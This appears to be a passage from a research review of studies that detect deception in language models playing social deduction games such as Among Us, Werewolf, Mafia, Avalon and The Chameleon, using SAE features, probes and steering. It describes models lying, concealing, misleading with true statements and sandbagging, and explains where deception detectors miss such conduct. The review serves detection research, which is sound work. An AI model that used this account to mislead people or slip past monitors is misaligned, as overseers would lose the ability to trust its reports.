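Selecting features by data can also pick out ones that track the instructions rather than the dishonesty. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) chose the two features per layer that differed most between truthful and deceptive prompts, and found nearly binary patterns, with one feature active almost only under truthful instructions. Such a feature clearly tracks which instruction the model received. In Among Us, a similar feature could score very well just by tracking the player's role.

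The largest difference between the studies is that the Among Us test compared impostors with crewmates, while every speaker in Secret Agenda had the same secret role. A feature that tracked the role would therefore have been active throughout Secret Agenda, as the secrecy feature was.

The two detection results also come from different models, since Gemma Scope covers Gemma 2 and the Among Us features are from Llama. Nobody has yet tried the two best Among Us features on the round-six speech. The Truthers and Liars version would help with that test by controlling for wording, because it can produce almost the same sentence as a truth and as a lie. It would not control for role, for which the best material is the set of Among Us statements that Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced within each side.

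Goodfire has since deprecated its SAE interface and API, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. The experiment is still possible because Goodfire had already released the SAEs in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

### How far to trust an auto-label

*DECODE* (2026), a study of how automatic labelling fails, notes that the models that write the labels are prone to unfaithful explanations. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a feature that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

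A label can also be correct but too broad. The feature for "mentions of living rooms" reached 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated them into French, because it was tracking an English phrase. A "deception" feature could easily be tied to news reports or crime fiction in the same way, and a reader couldn't tell this from the examples used to write its label.

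Some feature labels deserve more trust than others. Retraining an SAE from a different random start yields a partly different dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared features that tend to reappear with those that don't, testing whether each feature's label could predict which unseen texts would activate it. Perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among the stable features. Neither game study reports this kind of check on the features it used.

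The searchable list of feature labels was also incomplete. Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the features in its Llama 3.3 70B SAE, or roughly 2,300 of 65,000, because it considered them harmful. The removed features might have included some for manipulation.

### Steering that did not stop the lie

Both teams also tried to make the model honest by turning features up or down while it played. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested several features and strengths by hand. At low strength the impostors behaved as usual, and at high strength their text became incoherent. In the printed example, steered with the top feature, the impostor gives its action as "HONESTY IS THE BEST POLY", which is not a legal move. The example seems to come from the start of a game, before the impostor had done anything it might lie about, so it couldn't have shown a lie being prevented. It does show that the feature affects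 the output, since the impostor writes about honesty constantly, though partly to win the other players' trust.

DeLeeuw and colleagues steered more than 100 features of the same Llama model, at strengths from −1 to +1, in versions of the game that included Snails and Slugs. When they set the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to either extreme, the leader of the Slugs still claimed to be a Snail. Steering could suppress a topic, though, since the model stopped mentioning bananas when they turned down a feature for bananas.

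They found three exceptions. Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented the lie, but it badly damaged the text. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in prompts where it otherwise didn't. Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilt-ridden confessions that read like public apologies, although the feature's label has no obvious connection to honesty.

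These failures show that no single feature with a suitable label worked as a switch for the lie at the settings the teams tried. They don't show that the features play no part in lying. To a first approximation, adding a small vector Δ to the activations h changes an output F, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, by

change in F ≈ Δ · ∇F(h)

where the gradient ∇F(h) measures how sensitive the output is to a push in each direction. The formula contains no term for how strongly a feature correlates with lying. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such correlations don't in general determine the size of the effect, or even its sign.

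In one example, Gemma 2 completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of the removals that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe.

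A representation that can be detected perfectly can't always be used to control a model's behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a linear detector separated the models' representations of invented names from those of real ones with an AUROC of 1.000, but pushing the models along the detector's direction made them fabricate more about the invented names. A different direction, for refusing to answer, did change their behaviour, although it was a weak detector.

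Lying might also depend on many features at once, so that if one is lost, the others make up for it. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026) found this pattern in a model's refusals to answer questions about things it didn't know. Steering one feature didn't affect how well the refusals were calibrated, but removing 200 together had an effect four to eight standard deviations beyond that of removing random sets of the same size.

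There is good evidence that a closely related model can be steered away from lying by other means. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with an incentive to mislead a user. Luikham averaged the activations for deceptive and honest cases, took the difference as a direction, and subtracted it at layers 19 to 32. In scenarios where the model had fabricated an answer, subtracting a direction from instructed deception made it honest 97% of the time, and subtracting a direction from spontaneous deception made it honest 86% of the time. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 29 such scenarios. Random directions of the same strength also made the model honest in 35% of them, which is a reason to distrust steering results that lack this control.

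Luikham's directions came from data and acted on 14 layers. Goodfire's SAE covers only layer 50 of 80, and by then the model may have done most of the computation that leads it to lie. Steering directions worked best when taken from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception had an AUROC of only 0.604. Selecting features by how well they detect deception may therefore be a poor way to find ones that control it.

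Steering the Goodfire features can also change how truthfully a model answers. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered a handful of them, mainly to see how they affected a model's claims to be conscious. The set included "Acts of deception and dishonesty", the second-best detector in Among Us, and the "tactical deception" feature that had failed in Secret Agenda. In a side test on TruthfulQA, they steered two to four features together, at settings within ±0.6. The share of truthful answers was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified.

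The effect is large, but its meaning is uncertain. It is measured between suppression and amplification, so some of the gap may come from amplification making the answers worse in general. Giving a wrong answer about a popular misconception is also very different from denying a secret role. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* reports mixed results on a task closer to strategic deception, getting a model to stop underperforming on purpose. Goodfire features related to deception did only slightly better there than unrelated ones.

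Whether adjusting a feature stops a model from lying can depend heavily on the situation. In an earlier study of Claude 3 Sonnet, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a user asked the model to forget something, and it falsely claimed that it had. Fixing a feature for openness and honesty at a high value was enough to get an accurate answer. The model was not playing a game, and no prompt told it that winning was its only concern.

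### Features against plain probes

The finding of Kantamneni and colleagues that SAEs don't generally improve detection seems to hold for lies as well. The 0.967 in Among Us can't be set against the 0.996 of the best probe there, because one comes from Llama and the other from Phi-4. Moustafa and colleagues made the comparison within one model, Gemma 2 27B. They trained probes on the same deceptive texts, once on the ordinary activations and once on the SAE features, and tested them on four kinds of lie. These are the AUROCs for logistic regression:

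| Kind of lie | Activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Hiding that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Wrong multiple-choice answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The scores in the two columns are nearly equal, and all of them are poor. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie, using the model's reaction to a follow-up question, did much better with either representation. For hiding the user's gender, they reached 0.77 on activations and 0.78 on SAE features. The SAE evidently preserves most of the relevant information. Neither representation produced a detector that transfers from one kind of lie to another, though one might have hoped that a dictionary of separate concepts would help with that.

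In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, the best single feature from a dictionary of tens of thousands was good at telling known from unknown subjects. Its AUROC was 0.814, against 0.887 for a logistic regression on the full activations, and the difference was within the statistical uncertainty.

The reported advantages of SAEs have tended to shrink against stronger baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when every method used only the last token. Combining each feature's activations over all the tokens, which seems natural for a long game turn, raised this to 19.6%, but the plain probes were still limited to the last token. When they could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%.

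Goodfire says that, in its experience, smaller and sparser SAE dictionaries are better for steering, but it thinks they are likely to classify less well. A dictionary built for a steering product may therefore not be the best one for detecting impostors.

Readable features can still help expose bad detectors. Kantamneni and colleagues had an SAE feature that distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops. In that dataset, the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Their ordinary probe was also most active on punctuation when they ran it over a large body of other text, so the SAE made the flaw easier to notice but wasn't needed to find it.

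## Among Us, Mafia and Avalon transcripts: misleading without lying

A detector of false statements misses deception that doesn't use them. Two studies of Among Us give very different estimates of how much deception consists of false statements. About 2% of the utterances that Milkowski and Weninger's classifier marked as deceptive were falsifications. In *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the share is about 92%.

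### Two counts of the same game

Milkowski and Weninger ran 11 combinations of crew size and impostor count, with 100 games of each. They then had Gemini sort what the players said in meetings into three categories from interpersonal deception theory, which describes how people manage information when they mislead each other:

- Falsification is stating something the speaker knows to be false.
- Concealment is leaving out relevant facts.
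- Equivocation is vague language that misleads while remaining technically true, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened".

A fourth label covered broken or incomplete output. Gemini labeled the data three times and gave 87% of utterances the same label each time, so its labels were fairly stable.

The published scheme has no category for honest speech, though. If Gemini had to pick one of these four labels for every utterance, it would have counted an innocent player's vague remark as equivocation, and the 91.2% share for equivocation might mostly measure how vaguely Llama 3.2 talks. A separate analysis of the same meetings makes this more likely. It found that about 98% of all utterances were directives, such as a proposal that everyone check Electrical next, which asserts so little that it can hardly be a lie. The rate was nearly the same for impostors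 and crewmates.

Milkowski and Weninger also found that equivocation rose with the number of players ejected in a game (a rank correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.11 for falsification). They interpret this as impostors becoming more evasive under social pressure. But they seem to have counted equivocations per game, and games with more ejections have more meetings and so more talk of every kind. A rate per utterance would be better evidence. The evasiveness also didn't seem to help impostors win, since none of the three kinds of deception predicted who won.

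Ahn and colleagues rebuilt Among Us in Minecraft, where the agents see and move through a 3D world. Two of the developers annotated 48 games and settled on 23 kinds of deceptive act, and a language model then labelled games at scale. In 192 games played by GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, it found 4,492 deceptive acts of speech. These are the two studies' shares of verbal deception:

| Category | Milkowski and Weninger | Ahn and colleagues |
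|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 2.2% | 91.8% |
| Concealment | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Equivocation | 91.2% | 1.4% |
| Unclassified | 6.0% | none |

The players' instructions explain at most part of this. In half of the 192 games, the prompt told impostors to invent a specific alibi and gave "I wasn't near there" as an example of one that is too vague. But Ahn and colleagues also analysed 576 games in which the prompt contained only the rules and the role, and falsification still made up 91% to 98% of each of the six models' verbal deception.

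The coding probably matters more. Ahn and colleagues count an impostor's accusation against an innocent player as falsification, which accounts for 1,610 of their 4,124 cases. But an impostor who says that Noah has been quiet and should be watched may not have said anything false. Moving the accusations to equivocation would cut the falsification share from 92% to 56%. The scheme also has no obvious place for a vague alibi, because the only two acts it lists under equivocation are conceding a point as a defence and insisting that one is honest.

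A detector that caught 95% of falsehoods would catch about 2% of the verbal deception by the first count and 87% by the second. I wouldn't trust either count as an estimate of how often impostors lie. Both groups have complete game logs and could check each factual claim against them, but neither has done so for the whole set.

About 60% of the deceptive acts in Ahn and colleagues' 192 games were physical rather than spoken, most often pretending to do a task. The acts most strongly associated with winning were checking for witnesses before a kill and fleeing afterwards. Ahn and colleagues concede that some of these acts may just be competent play. Still, a detector of false statements would miss all the physical acts, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's probe was also weak on actions.

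### Truth probes on misleading truths

In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) challenges the assumption that a detector of knowing falsehoods would catch all strategic deception. Berger uses a US perjury case in which an examiner asked a Mr. Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that his company had had one for about six months, in Zurich. This was true, but it implied that he had never had a personal account, and he had.

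Berger first tested whether models can mislead without lying. Berger gave Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B 97 factual questions, each with three ready-made answers: an honest one, a lie and a misleading truth. Berger prompted the models to deceive without lying. For a question about what hippos eat, the misleading truth was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras.

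Random guessing would select the misleading truth about 32 times. Gemma chose it 50 times and Llama 34 times. With two worked examples in the prompt, Gemma chose it 74 times and Llama 67, while Mistral chose it only 22 times and mostly gave the honest answer. Picking a misleading answer from a list is much easier than inventing one in a meeting, so these results are weak evidence about what a model would do unprompted, but they do show that two fairly small models could tell a misleading truth from a lie.

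The second experiment tested whether a truth probe would notice the difference. Berger trained probes on 6,217 true and false statements, using the outputs of the ten attention heads that best predicted truth. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.) One version of each probe learned from bare statements. The other learned from the same statements placed in a short dialogue, as answers to questions. Berger then ran all the ready-made answers through the models and counted how many the probes flagged:

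| Model and training text | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bare statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, bare statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral, bare statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The probes trained on bare statements missed about half of the misleading truths and about a fifth of the lies. Training on dialogue closed much of this gap, even though the labels still marked statements only as true or false. Berger suggests that the dialogue-trained probes may have picked up something about deceptiveness or communicative function.

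The probes may instead be reacting to answers that don't fit the question. A remark about predators is a strange reply to a question about hippos, whereas every question in the training dialogues was written to fit its statement. Mistral's dialogue probe flagged more misleading truths than lies, which is hard to explain if it was detecting falsehood, though it was also only 61% accurate on its own test set. Testing the probes on irrelevant but harmless answers would show whether poor fit is enough to trigger them.

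No model was trying to deceive in this second experiment either. Berger supplied the answers, and the dialogues contained no instruction to mislead, so the results concern how a model represents misleading text that it reads.

Berger proposes adding misleading truths to the training data and, more ambitiously, probing for second-order beliefs, meaning what the model represents its listener as believing. An output would count as deceptive if the model represents it as leading the listener to believe something the model represents as false. This would cover Bronston's answer and an impostor who truthfully reports finishing some tasks but leaves out the killing. It would require reliable readings of both the model's own beliefs and the beliefs it attributes to the listener, instead of just one of these. Berger cautions that it is unclear whether such representations cause a model's deception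 in the way that beliefs cause a person's.

*AgentDecept* tries the first proposal outside games. It trains separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation in tool-using agents. Real examples of concealment and equivocation were limited, so Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote more from 12 scenario templates. Hollinsworth and colleagues defend the narrower target of detecting falsehoods, arguing that it still catches many of the most salient kinds of misbehaviour. Whether that is good enough in Among Us depends heavily on which of the two counts is more accurate.

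### Asking the speaker

*WOLF* takes all its deception labels from the speakers themselves, whereas an outside judge has to guess whether a vague remark was meant to mislead. In its version of Werewolf, two werewolves hide among four villagers, a seer who can inspect one player's role each night, and a doctor who can protect one player. After every public statement, the speaker privately reports whether it was deceptive and in what way, and the other players record their suspicions.

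In the headline results, from 100 games and 7,320 statements, werewolves deceived on 31% of their turns and the other players judged statements with 52% accuracy. The detailed results don't match these. They cover 324 statements, and werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements (76%) as deceptive, while villagers labelled 107 of their 150 (71%).

If the detailed figures are right, players with no secret role to protect confess to deception about as often as werewolves do. *WOLF* attributes this to villagers who admit to hedging and cautious omissions. That may be right, but the question itself may also encourage models to find something to confess. Either way, a label that applies to most of what everyone says is not much use for training or testing a lie detector.

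The 52% accuracy is lower than players would have achieved by distrusting every statement, since about 72% of the judgements concerned statements that the speaker had called deceptive. The published counts give an accuracy of 57%, which is still well below 72%. As a continuous score, the players' suspicion had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.58.

The speakers' reports give a third estimate of how often deceptive statements are false. Of the 284 statements labeled deceptive in this breakdown, 129 were omissions, 76 distortions, 51 misdirections and 28 fabrications. Fabrications therefore made up about 10%, though some of the distortions may also have been false. Players flagged 57.5% of the omissions and 40.1% of the fabrications, although *WOLF*, which reports these figures, concludes that players miss omissions and catch fabrications. They also flagged 51.4% of the statements that the speaker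 had called truthful.

### What the words alone give away

A probe that reads a player's activations is informative only if it does better than a careful reader of the transcript. The players in *WOLF* were poor readers, so a probe could do better than them without being informative.

For *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had copies of GPT-4o play 35 games of Mafia, each with two mafia members among ten players, and collected 28 games that people had played under similar rules. A separate model, GPT-4-Turbo, read the transcripts with the roles removed and named two players as mafia. It got at least one right in 52.3% of the transcripts from models and 58.6% of those from people. Random guessing would have done so in about 38% and 40%, respectively.

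Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people, but the difference is too small to support this. The percentages come from 111 and 87 transcripts, many of them the same game cut off after different days. Even if all the transcripts were independent, the gap of about 6 points would be smaller than its standard error of 7. The transcripts also differ greatly in length, with nearly 30,000 words in a typical game between models and about 430 in a typical human game. Kao and colleagues reply that the detector did better when it saw more days of play, so length was not overwhelming it. But later days also add votes and eliminations, which are a different kind of evidence.

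The detector could identify the mafia somewhat better than chance without access to any activations. The study can't show that it was detecting lies, because Kao and colleagues define everything a mafia member says as a lie.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,404 public utterances from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf, played by 12 models, in *Tells of a Lying Machine*. They state that they did not check whether any of the utterances were true. Roles in the game have different jobs. A seer reports inspections, so comparing the whole wolf side with the whole good side partly measures who has inspections to report. To avoid this, they compared ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers.

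Some differences remained. Wolves used slightly more words of both certainty and uncertainty. They also seemed more emotional, but that difference disappeared when Cui and colleagues removed one word from their word list, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". Human raters who didn't know the roles gave wolves higher scores for defensive over-explanation, emotional emphasis, talking about themselves and presenting themselves as trustworthy.

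Five language models then classified speakers as wolves or villagers from a single short utterance, without the game history, after seeing two labelled examples of each. Their accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 70.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A classifier trained on far more examples did better still. Using only the frequencies of short character sequences, it separated the wolf side from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy. The same method separated the good side's special roles from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, though neither group is on the wolf side. Differences in what the roles talk about were evidently easy for the classifier to learn. Utterances from the same game could appear in both the training and test data, so both figures may be too high.

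Golechha and Garriga-Alonso report no such text classifier for the Among Us speeches on which their probe reached an AUROC of 0.984. AUROC and accuracy aren't directly comparable, but the Werewolf result makes it plausible that a classifier would do well on these speeches too. A fair comparison would train the probe and the classifier on the same labels.

Cui and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of a role. They took 200 moments at which a villager had spoken and had six models write a speech for each, once as an ordinary villager and once as a wolf told to sound like a villager, with the same public conversation in both cases. The wolves' speeches still contained more words of certainty, so something about the assignment affected the wording. But the prompt changed both the identity and the speaking goal, so we can't tell from this experiment which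 was responsible.

### Avalon and concealment on the honest side

In these games, players outside the hidden minority can also have reason to deceive. In Avalon, a good team tries to complete three of five missions while a few evil players try to sabotage them. One good player, Merlin, knows who the evil players are. If the good team completes three missions, the evil players can still win by identifying Merlin in a single guess, so Merlin has to help the team while hiding this knowledge.

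Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, ran 188 games of Avalon with GPT-5.1. Merlin, a player on the good side, knows which players are evil, and the prompt tells Merlin to guide the team subtly without revealing this knowledge. Suppose Merlin knows that Bob is evil and says only that Alice and Diana would make a good first team. The statement may be sincere, but Merlin is also trying to pass for an ordinary player. If deception means misleading others for advantage, Merlin is deceiving the other players. Labels based on a player's side would still mark the remark as honest because Merlin is good, so a detector that correctly flagged it would be scored as making a false positive.

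The evil players can also mislead without saying anything false, for example by letting early missions succeed to earn trust and then sabotaging a later one. Ellawela found this strategy in 9 of 12 games in which GPT-5.1 used medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 other five-player games at low effort. The samples are small, but the difference is plausible because the strategy depends on planning ahead. A truth probe has no false statement to detect here, because the deceptive act is a secret choice to play "success".

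Ellawela's data consist of discussions, votes, missions and written reflections. The players wrote the reflections after learning everyone's role, so their descriptions of who had seemed "subtle" or "straightforward" may owe a lot to hindsight. The newer *AVCORP* (2026) is a collection of Avalon games in which one player investigates the others. That player's written reasoning serves as the reference answer for detecting deception. *Looking Into The Past*, also from 2026, tries to detect deception in individual messages instead of identifying roles, partly because players on both sides may lie.

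As of early December 2026, there seems to be no Avalon study that reads a model's activations. The existing Avalon studies record behaviour and stated reasoning, which can't show what a model represents while it conceals something. With an open-weight model, researchers could compare activations when the model plays Merlin and when it plays an ordinary good player. The two roles share a team and a goal, but only Merlin has a secret to keep. A detector that fired on Merlin and the evil players, but not on the ordinary good player, would at least be tracking something other than a player's team.

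## The Chameleon: what an agent infers and what it reports

In the Among Us studies, a probe could do well by detecting a trace of a role stated in the prompt. Probes can't rely on this in The Chameleon, because innocent players' prompts don't identify the chameleon. Sobotka and colleagues still recovered the chameleon's identity from the players' activations, and did so more accurately than by asking the players directly. The players' less accurate answers weren't lies, though, and the probes may owe some of their advantage to their training.

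### A round of the game

In this version, four players see a category and 16 possible words, and everyone except the chameleon learns which word is secret. After the players give clues and vote, the chameleon wins by escaping or, if caught, by guessing the secret word.

In one example round, the category is historical periods and the secret word is "industrial revolution". The clues, in order, are "Factory", "Innovation", "Steam" and "Coal". Player 3, who knows the word, suspects player 2. The suspicion is reasonable because "Innovation" would fit the Renaissance about as well. Player 3 can only reach it by comparing the clues with the secret word.

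Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu point out in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) that both sides in the Chameleon need ambiguity rather than explicit lies. The innocent players have to show one another that they know the secret word without giving it away, and the chameleon has to hide that it doesn't know the word.

Models are bad at the first of these. In 100 games among copies of Llama 3.1 70B, the group voted out the chameleon 44% of the time, compared with 25% for random voting. Qwen3 32B groups did so 38% of the time. But the caught chameleons guessed the word 86% of the time for Llama and 71% for Qwen3, because the clues were too obvious. When the word was Burger King, the innocent Llama players said "Whopper", "Bun" and "Patty". A group that gave clues that revealed nothing and always voted for player 1 would win 1/4 × 15/16, or about 23%, of its games.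 Llama's innocent players won 6%, and GPT-5's won none.

### Reading the answer and asking for it

Sobotka and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They collected 1,168 games, one for each of the 16 words in each of 73 categories. They trained linear probes on 65% of the games, chose the layer and other settings on 15%, and tested on the rest. Each probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt to estimate the probability that each player was the chameleon.

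For the verbal probe, they gave the model the same context, asked who the chameleon was, and told it to reply with only a player number. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible numbers. Their two baselines were guessing at random and always giving the most common answer in the training data.

The activation probes beat both baselines and the verbal answers at identifying the chameleon. Sobotka and colleagues show each model's accuracy only as a bar on a chart, so this is better treated as a ranking than as a measured gap. The random baseline is also a little too easy to beat. An innocent player can rule itself out, which leaves three suspects, so a probe could reach 33% without any information about the clues.

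The votes in the earlier games give a rough idea of how well these models do when they answer in words. Karabag and colleagues asked for votes in almost the same words as the later verbal probe, adding a reminder that the chameleon doesn't know the secret word. But the 44% and 38% are whole-group results from different games, so they can't replace the missing values.

Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models form accurate implicit beliefs but don't report them faithfully. This may be right, but the comparison favours the probe. The probe was trained on about 760 games labelled with the correct answers, while the model was given no examples. If a model tends to accuse whoever spoke first, a probe can learn to correct for this bias, which will remain in the verbal answer. A fairer test would fit a small classifier to the probabilities in the verbal answers, using the same training games,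 and measure how much of the gap remains.

The instruction to reply with only a number may also have hurt the verbal answers, since it leaves no room to compare the clues in writing. When Sobotka and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the verbal questions and let them reason on a scratchpad first, the answers were much more accurate in almost every task. GPT-5.4 mini, which had no scratchpad, was about as accurate as the best open model or slightly more so. The activations of these closed models are not available, so nobody can say whether a gap remains.

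### The secret word goes the other way

The chameleon also has something to infer, namely the secret word. Here the verbal answers were more accurate than the readings from the activations.

Sobotka and colleagues used the model's own embedding of each of the 16 candidate words, which is the vector that represents the word itself. They measured how strongly the activations pointed along each embedding and turned the results into probabilities. An ordinary probe wouldn't have worked because each category has its own words and each word was the secret in just one game, so a classifier would have had no training examples for the words in its test set.

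This method needs no training, but it assumes that a model represents "the secret word is pizza" in the same direction as the word "pizza", which may not be true in the middle layers. Sobotka and colleagues attribute the reversal to this weaker method. They are probably right, since the chameleons in the earlier games were so good at guessing the word when asked.

However, the same explanation counts against their reading of the identity result. The verbal answers did worse than a trained probe but better than an untrained one, so training could explain much of the difference in which method does better. This is only suggestive, because the two tasks also differ in other ways.

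They do have evidence from their matrix games, where two players repeatedly choose between two actions, that the probes aren't simply learning the task themselves. They measured how much a probe shortens the message needed to transmit the correct labels, where each mistake the probe makes while still learning lengthens the message. At the best layer of Llama, the message was 1.85 times as long without the probe as with it, so the information must be fairly easy to extract. But we can't tell from this how well the model would have answered in words after seeing the same examples.

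### The control that The Chameleon lacks

Sobotka and colleagues trained a second linear predictor on the raw game information to control for the possibility that a probe merely computes a hidden fact from observations the model has stored. They ran this control only with Llama and only on the matrix games.

The raw-data predictor failed on the opponent's type and predicted the game's equilibrium no better than chance, while the probe did clearly better on the equilibrium. But the predictor nearly matched the probe at estimating how often an opponent chose each action, which takes little more than counting.

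In The Chameleon, the same control would probably make the probe look better than it is. Whether a clue is suspicious depends on the clue and the secret word together, and a linear predictor that receives the two as separate inputs can't easily combine them. A stronger baseline would be a simple rule that accuses whoever gave the clue least associated with the secret word.

Karabag and colleagues built a predictor that guesses the secret word by counting the web pages that contain both a clue and a candidate word. After a single clue from GPT-4o, it picked the right word about 40% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. The same counts could rank the players by how badly their clues fit.

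If the probe did no better than such a rule, it might be detecting an odd clue rather than a judgement about a player. The two usually coincide, but not always. A vague clue from the first speaker is more suspicious than a good clue from the last, who could imitate three earlier clues. A representation of who the chameleon is should therefore take speaking order into account.

The result doesn't seem to depend on the game's wording. Sobotka and colleagues rewrote the game as a meeting of four analysts at an investment firm, one of whom is a spy for a rival. The spy has a codebook of possible passphrases but doesn't know which one is active. Probes still identified the spy more accurately than verbal answers did.

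### Beliefs that stop following the evidence

An accurate guess at the end of a round could come from steady updating or from one lucky comparison. To find out how the decoded beliefs change, Sobotka and colleagues compared them with Bayes' rule after each clue. If b(i) is the probability that player i is the chameleon, the rule requires

log [bₜ(i) / bₜ(j)] − log [bₜ₋₁(i) / bₜ₋₁(j)] = log [P(clue | i) / P(clue | j)]

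The left side is the change in the odds between two suspects after clue t. The right side is how much better the clue fits one suspect being the chameleon than the other. If "Innovation" is three times as likely when player 2 is the chameleon as when player 4 is, the odds on player 2 against player 4 should triple, whatever they were before.

The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between the two sides over many games and pairs of suspects. A value of 1 means that the changes in belief are proportional to the evidence. The changes could still all be too small, so Sobotka and colleagues also report the slope of the line relating the two sides.

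Early in a game, the decoded beliefs followed Bayes' rule much better than the verbal ones. Both got worse over time. The coefficient for decoded beliefs fell below half its initial value by the third turn in The Chameleon and poker, and by about the tenth round in the matrix games. Llama's updates in the matrix games started at about the right size and became too small, so the model seemed to react less and less to new evidence.

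The drift is less certain in The Chameleon than in the matrix games, where the probability of each action is known exactly. In The Chameleon, the right side of the equation is an estimate, based on the probability the model gives to a clue when told that a particular player is the chameleon. Errors in these estimates lower the correlation even if the beliefs are sound. The effect would grow if later clues carried less evidence, because the same noise would obscure smaller changes. Karabag and colleagues found that later clues reveal less about the secret word, but they didn't test what the clues reveal about the chameleon.

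### Steering toward another word

Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the directions they had found influence what a player does. They steered the activations toward a different belief and checked whether the player's choices moved closer to those it made in a game where that belief was true, which would happen about half the time by chance. In the matrix games, steering toward a different opponent strategy succeeded in around 70% of trials. In poker, steering gpt-oss 20B toward the belief that its opponent held a higher card did no better than chance. In The Chameleon, they steered toward a different secret word. They describe the effects across the games as consistent but limited.

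The limited effect of steering in The Chameleon is weak evidence about whether beliefs matter there, because the steering apparently used the same word embeddings as the weak readout. A direction that barely reveals which word a player has in mind is a poor candidate for changing it. Nobody steered along the directions from the probes for the chameleon's identity, so it is still unknown whether they affect a vote.

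Steering with a direction learned from play can have a clear effect in this game. Karabag and colleagues told innocent players how revealing to be on a scale from 1 to 10 and used the difference between the average activations at levels 9 and 3 as the direction. Pushing Llama toward the concealing end changed its clues for Machu Picchu from "Inca", "Andes" and "Peru" to "Mountain", "Fog" and "Terrain". Caught chameleons then guessed the secret word 48% of the time, down from 86%. Telling the players to be as cryptic as possible lowered this only to 68%.

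However, the steered clues may just have been worse. The steering on Llama was more than twice as strong as the range covered by the instructions, and the steered group identified the chameleon in only 21% of games, no better than random voting. The Qwen results are better evidence of skilful concealment, because its chameleons' success at guessing fell from 71% to 56% while the group caught the chameleon about as often as before. Neither result was compared with steering in a random direction, a control Luikham used when steering models away from fabrication.

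A more direct way to influence a player is to write the decoded belief into its prompt. Sobotka and colleagues found that this changed the players' choices considerably, but it didn't consistently improve their results in any of the games.

### Why a wrong answer is not a lie

A player whose decoded and reported beliefs differ is probably not lying about who the chameleon is. The experimenter asks for the player's belief outside play, and no other player sees the answer. An innocent player also has nothing to gain from a false answer, because it wins only if the group finds the chameleon.

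A more accurate probe also doesn't show that the model believed its own answer was false. A model may compute something without using it in its answer. In the matrix games, probes could often recover the answer the model would give even more easily than the truth. Probes can therefore recover two conflicting answers from the same activations, and calling either one the model's real belief requires further argument.

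This version of The Chameleon also has no discussion before the vote, so the players never publicly say whom they suspect. A test for lies would need to compare such statements with both the probe's output and the player's private answer. Preferably, the statements would come from a player with a reason to protect someone.

### Asking players on a copy of the game

Private questions can reveal a good deal even without access to activations. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) presents a version of Mafia in which every living player answers questions after each public message. The program asks the questions in a copy of the player's conversation and never adds the answers to the original, so the player can't remember being asked.

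The questioning doesn't seem to affect the games much. The Mafia won 84 of 120 games with the questions and 89 of 120 without them, although a sample this size could miss a difference of ten percentage points.

The answers were often confident and wrong. In 30 Russian-language games played by a DeepSeek model, players outside the Mafia made 722 guesses about roles with a stated confidence of at least 80%. These guesses had an average confidence of 89.6%, but only 61.4% were correct. In a separate set of games, 49.0% of GPT-4o-mini's guesses were correct, at an average confidence of 86.5%. The DeepSeek players also predicted that another player suspected them about 2.6 times as often as the other players' reports confirmed it.

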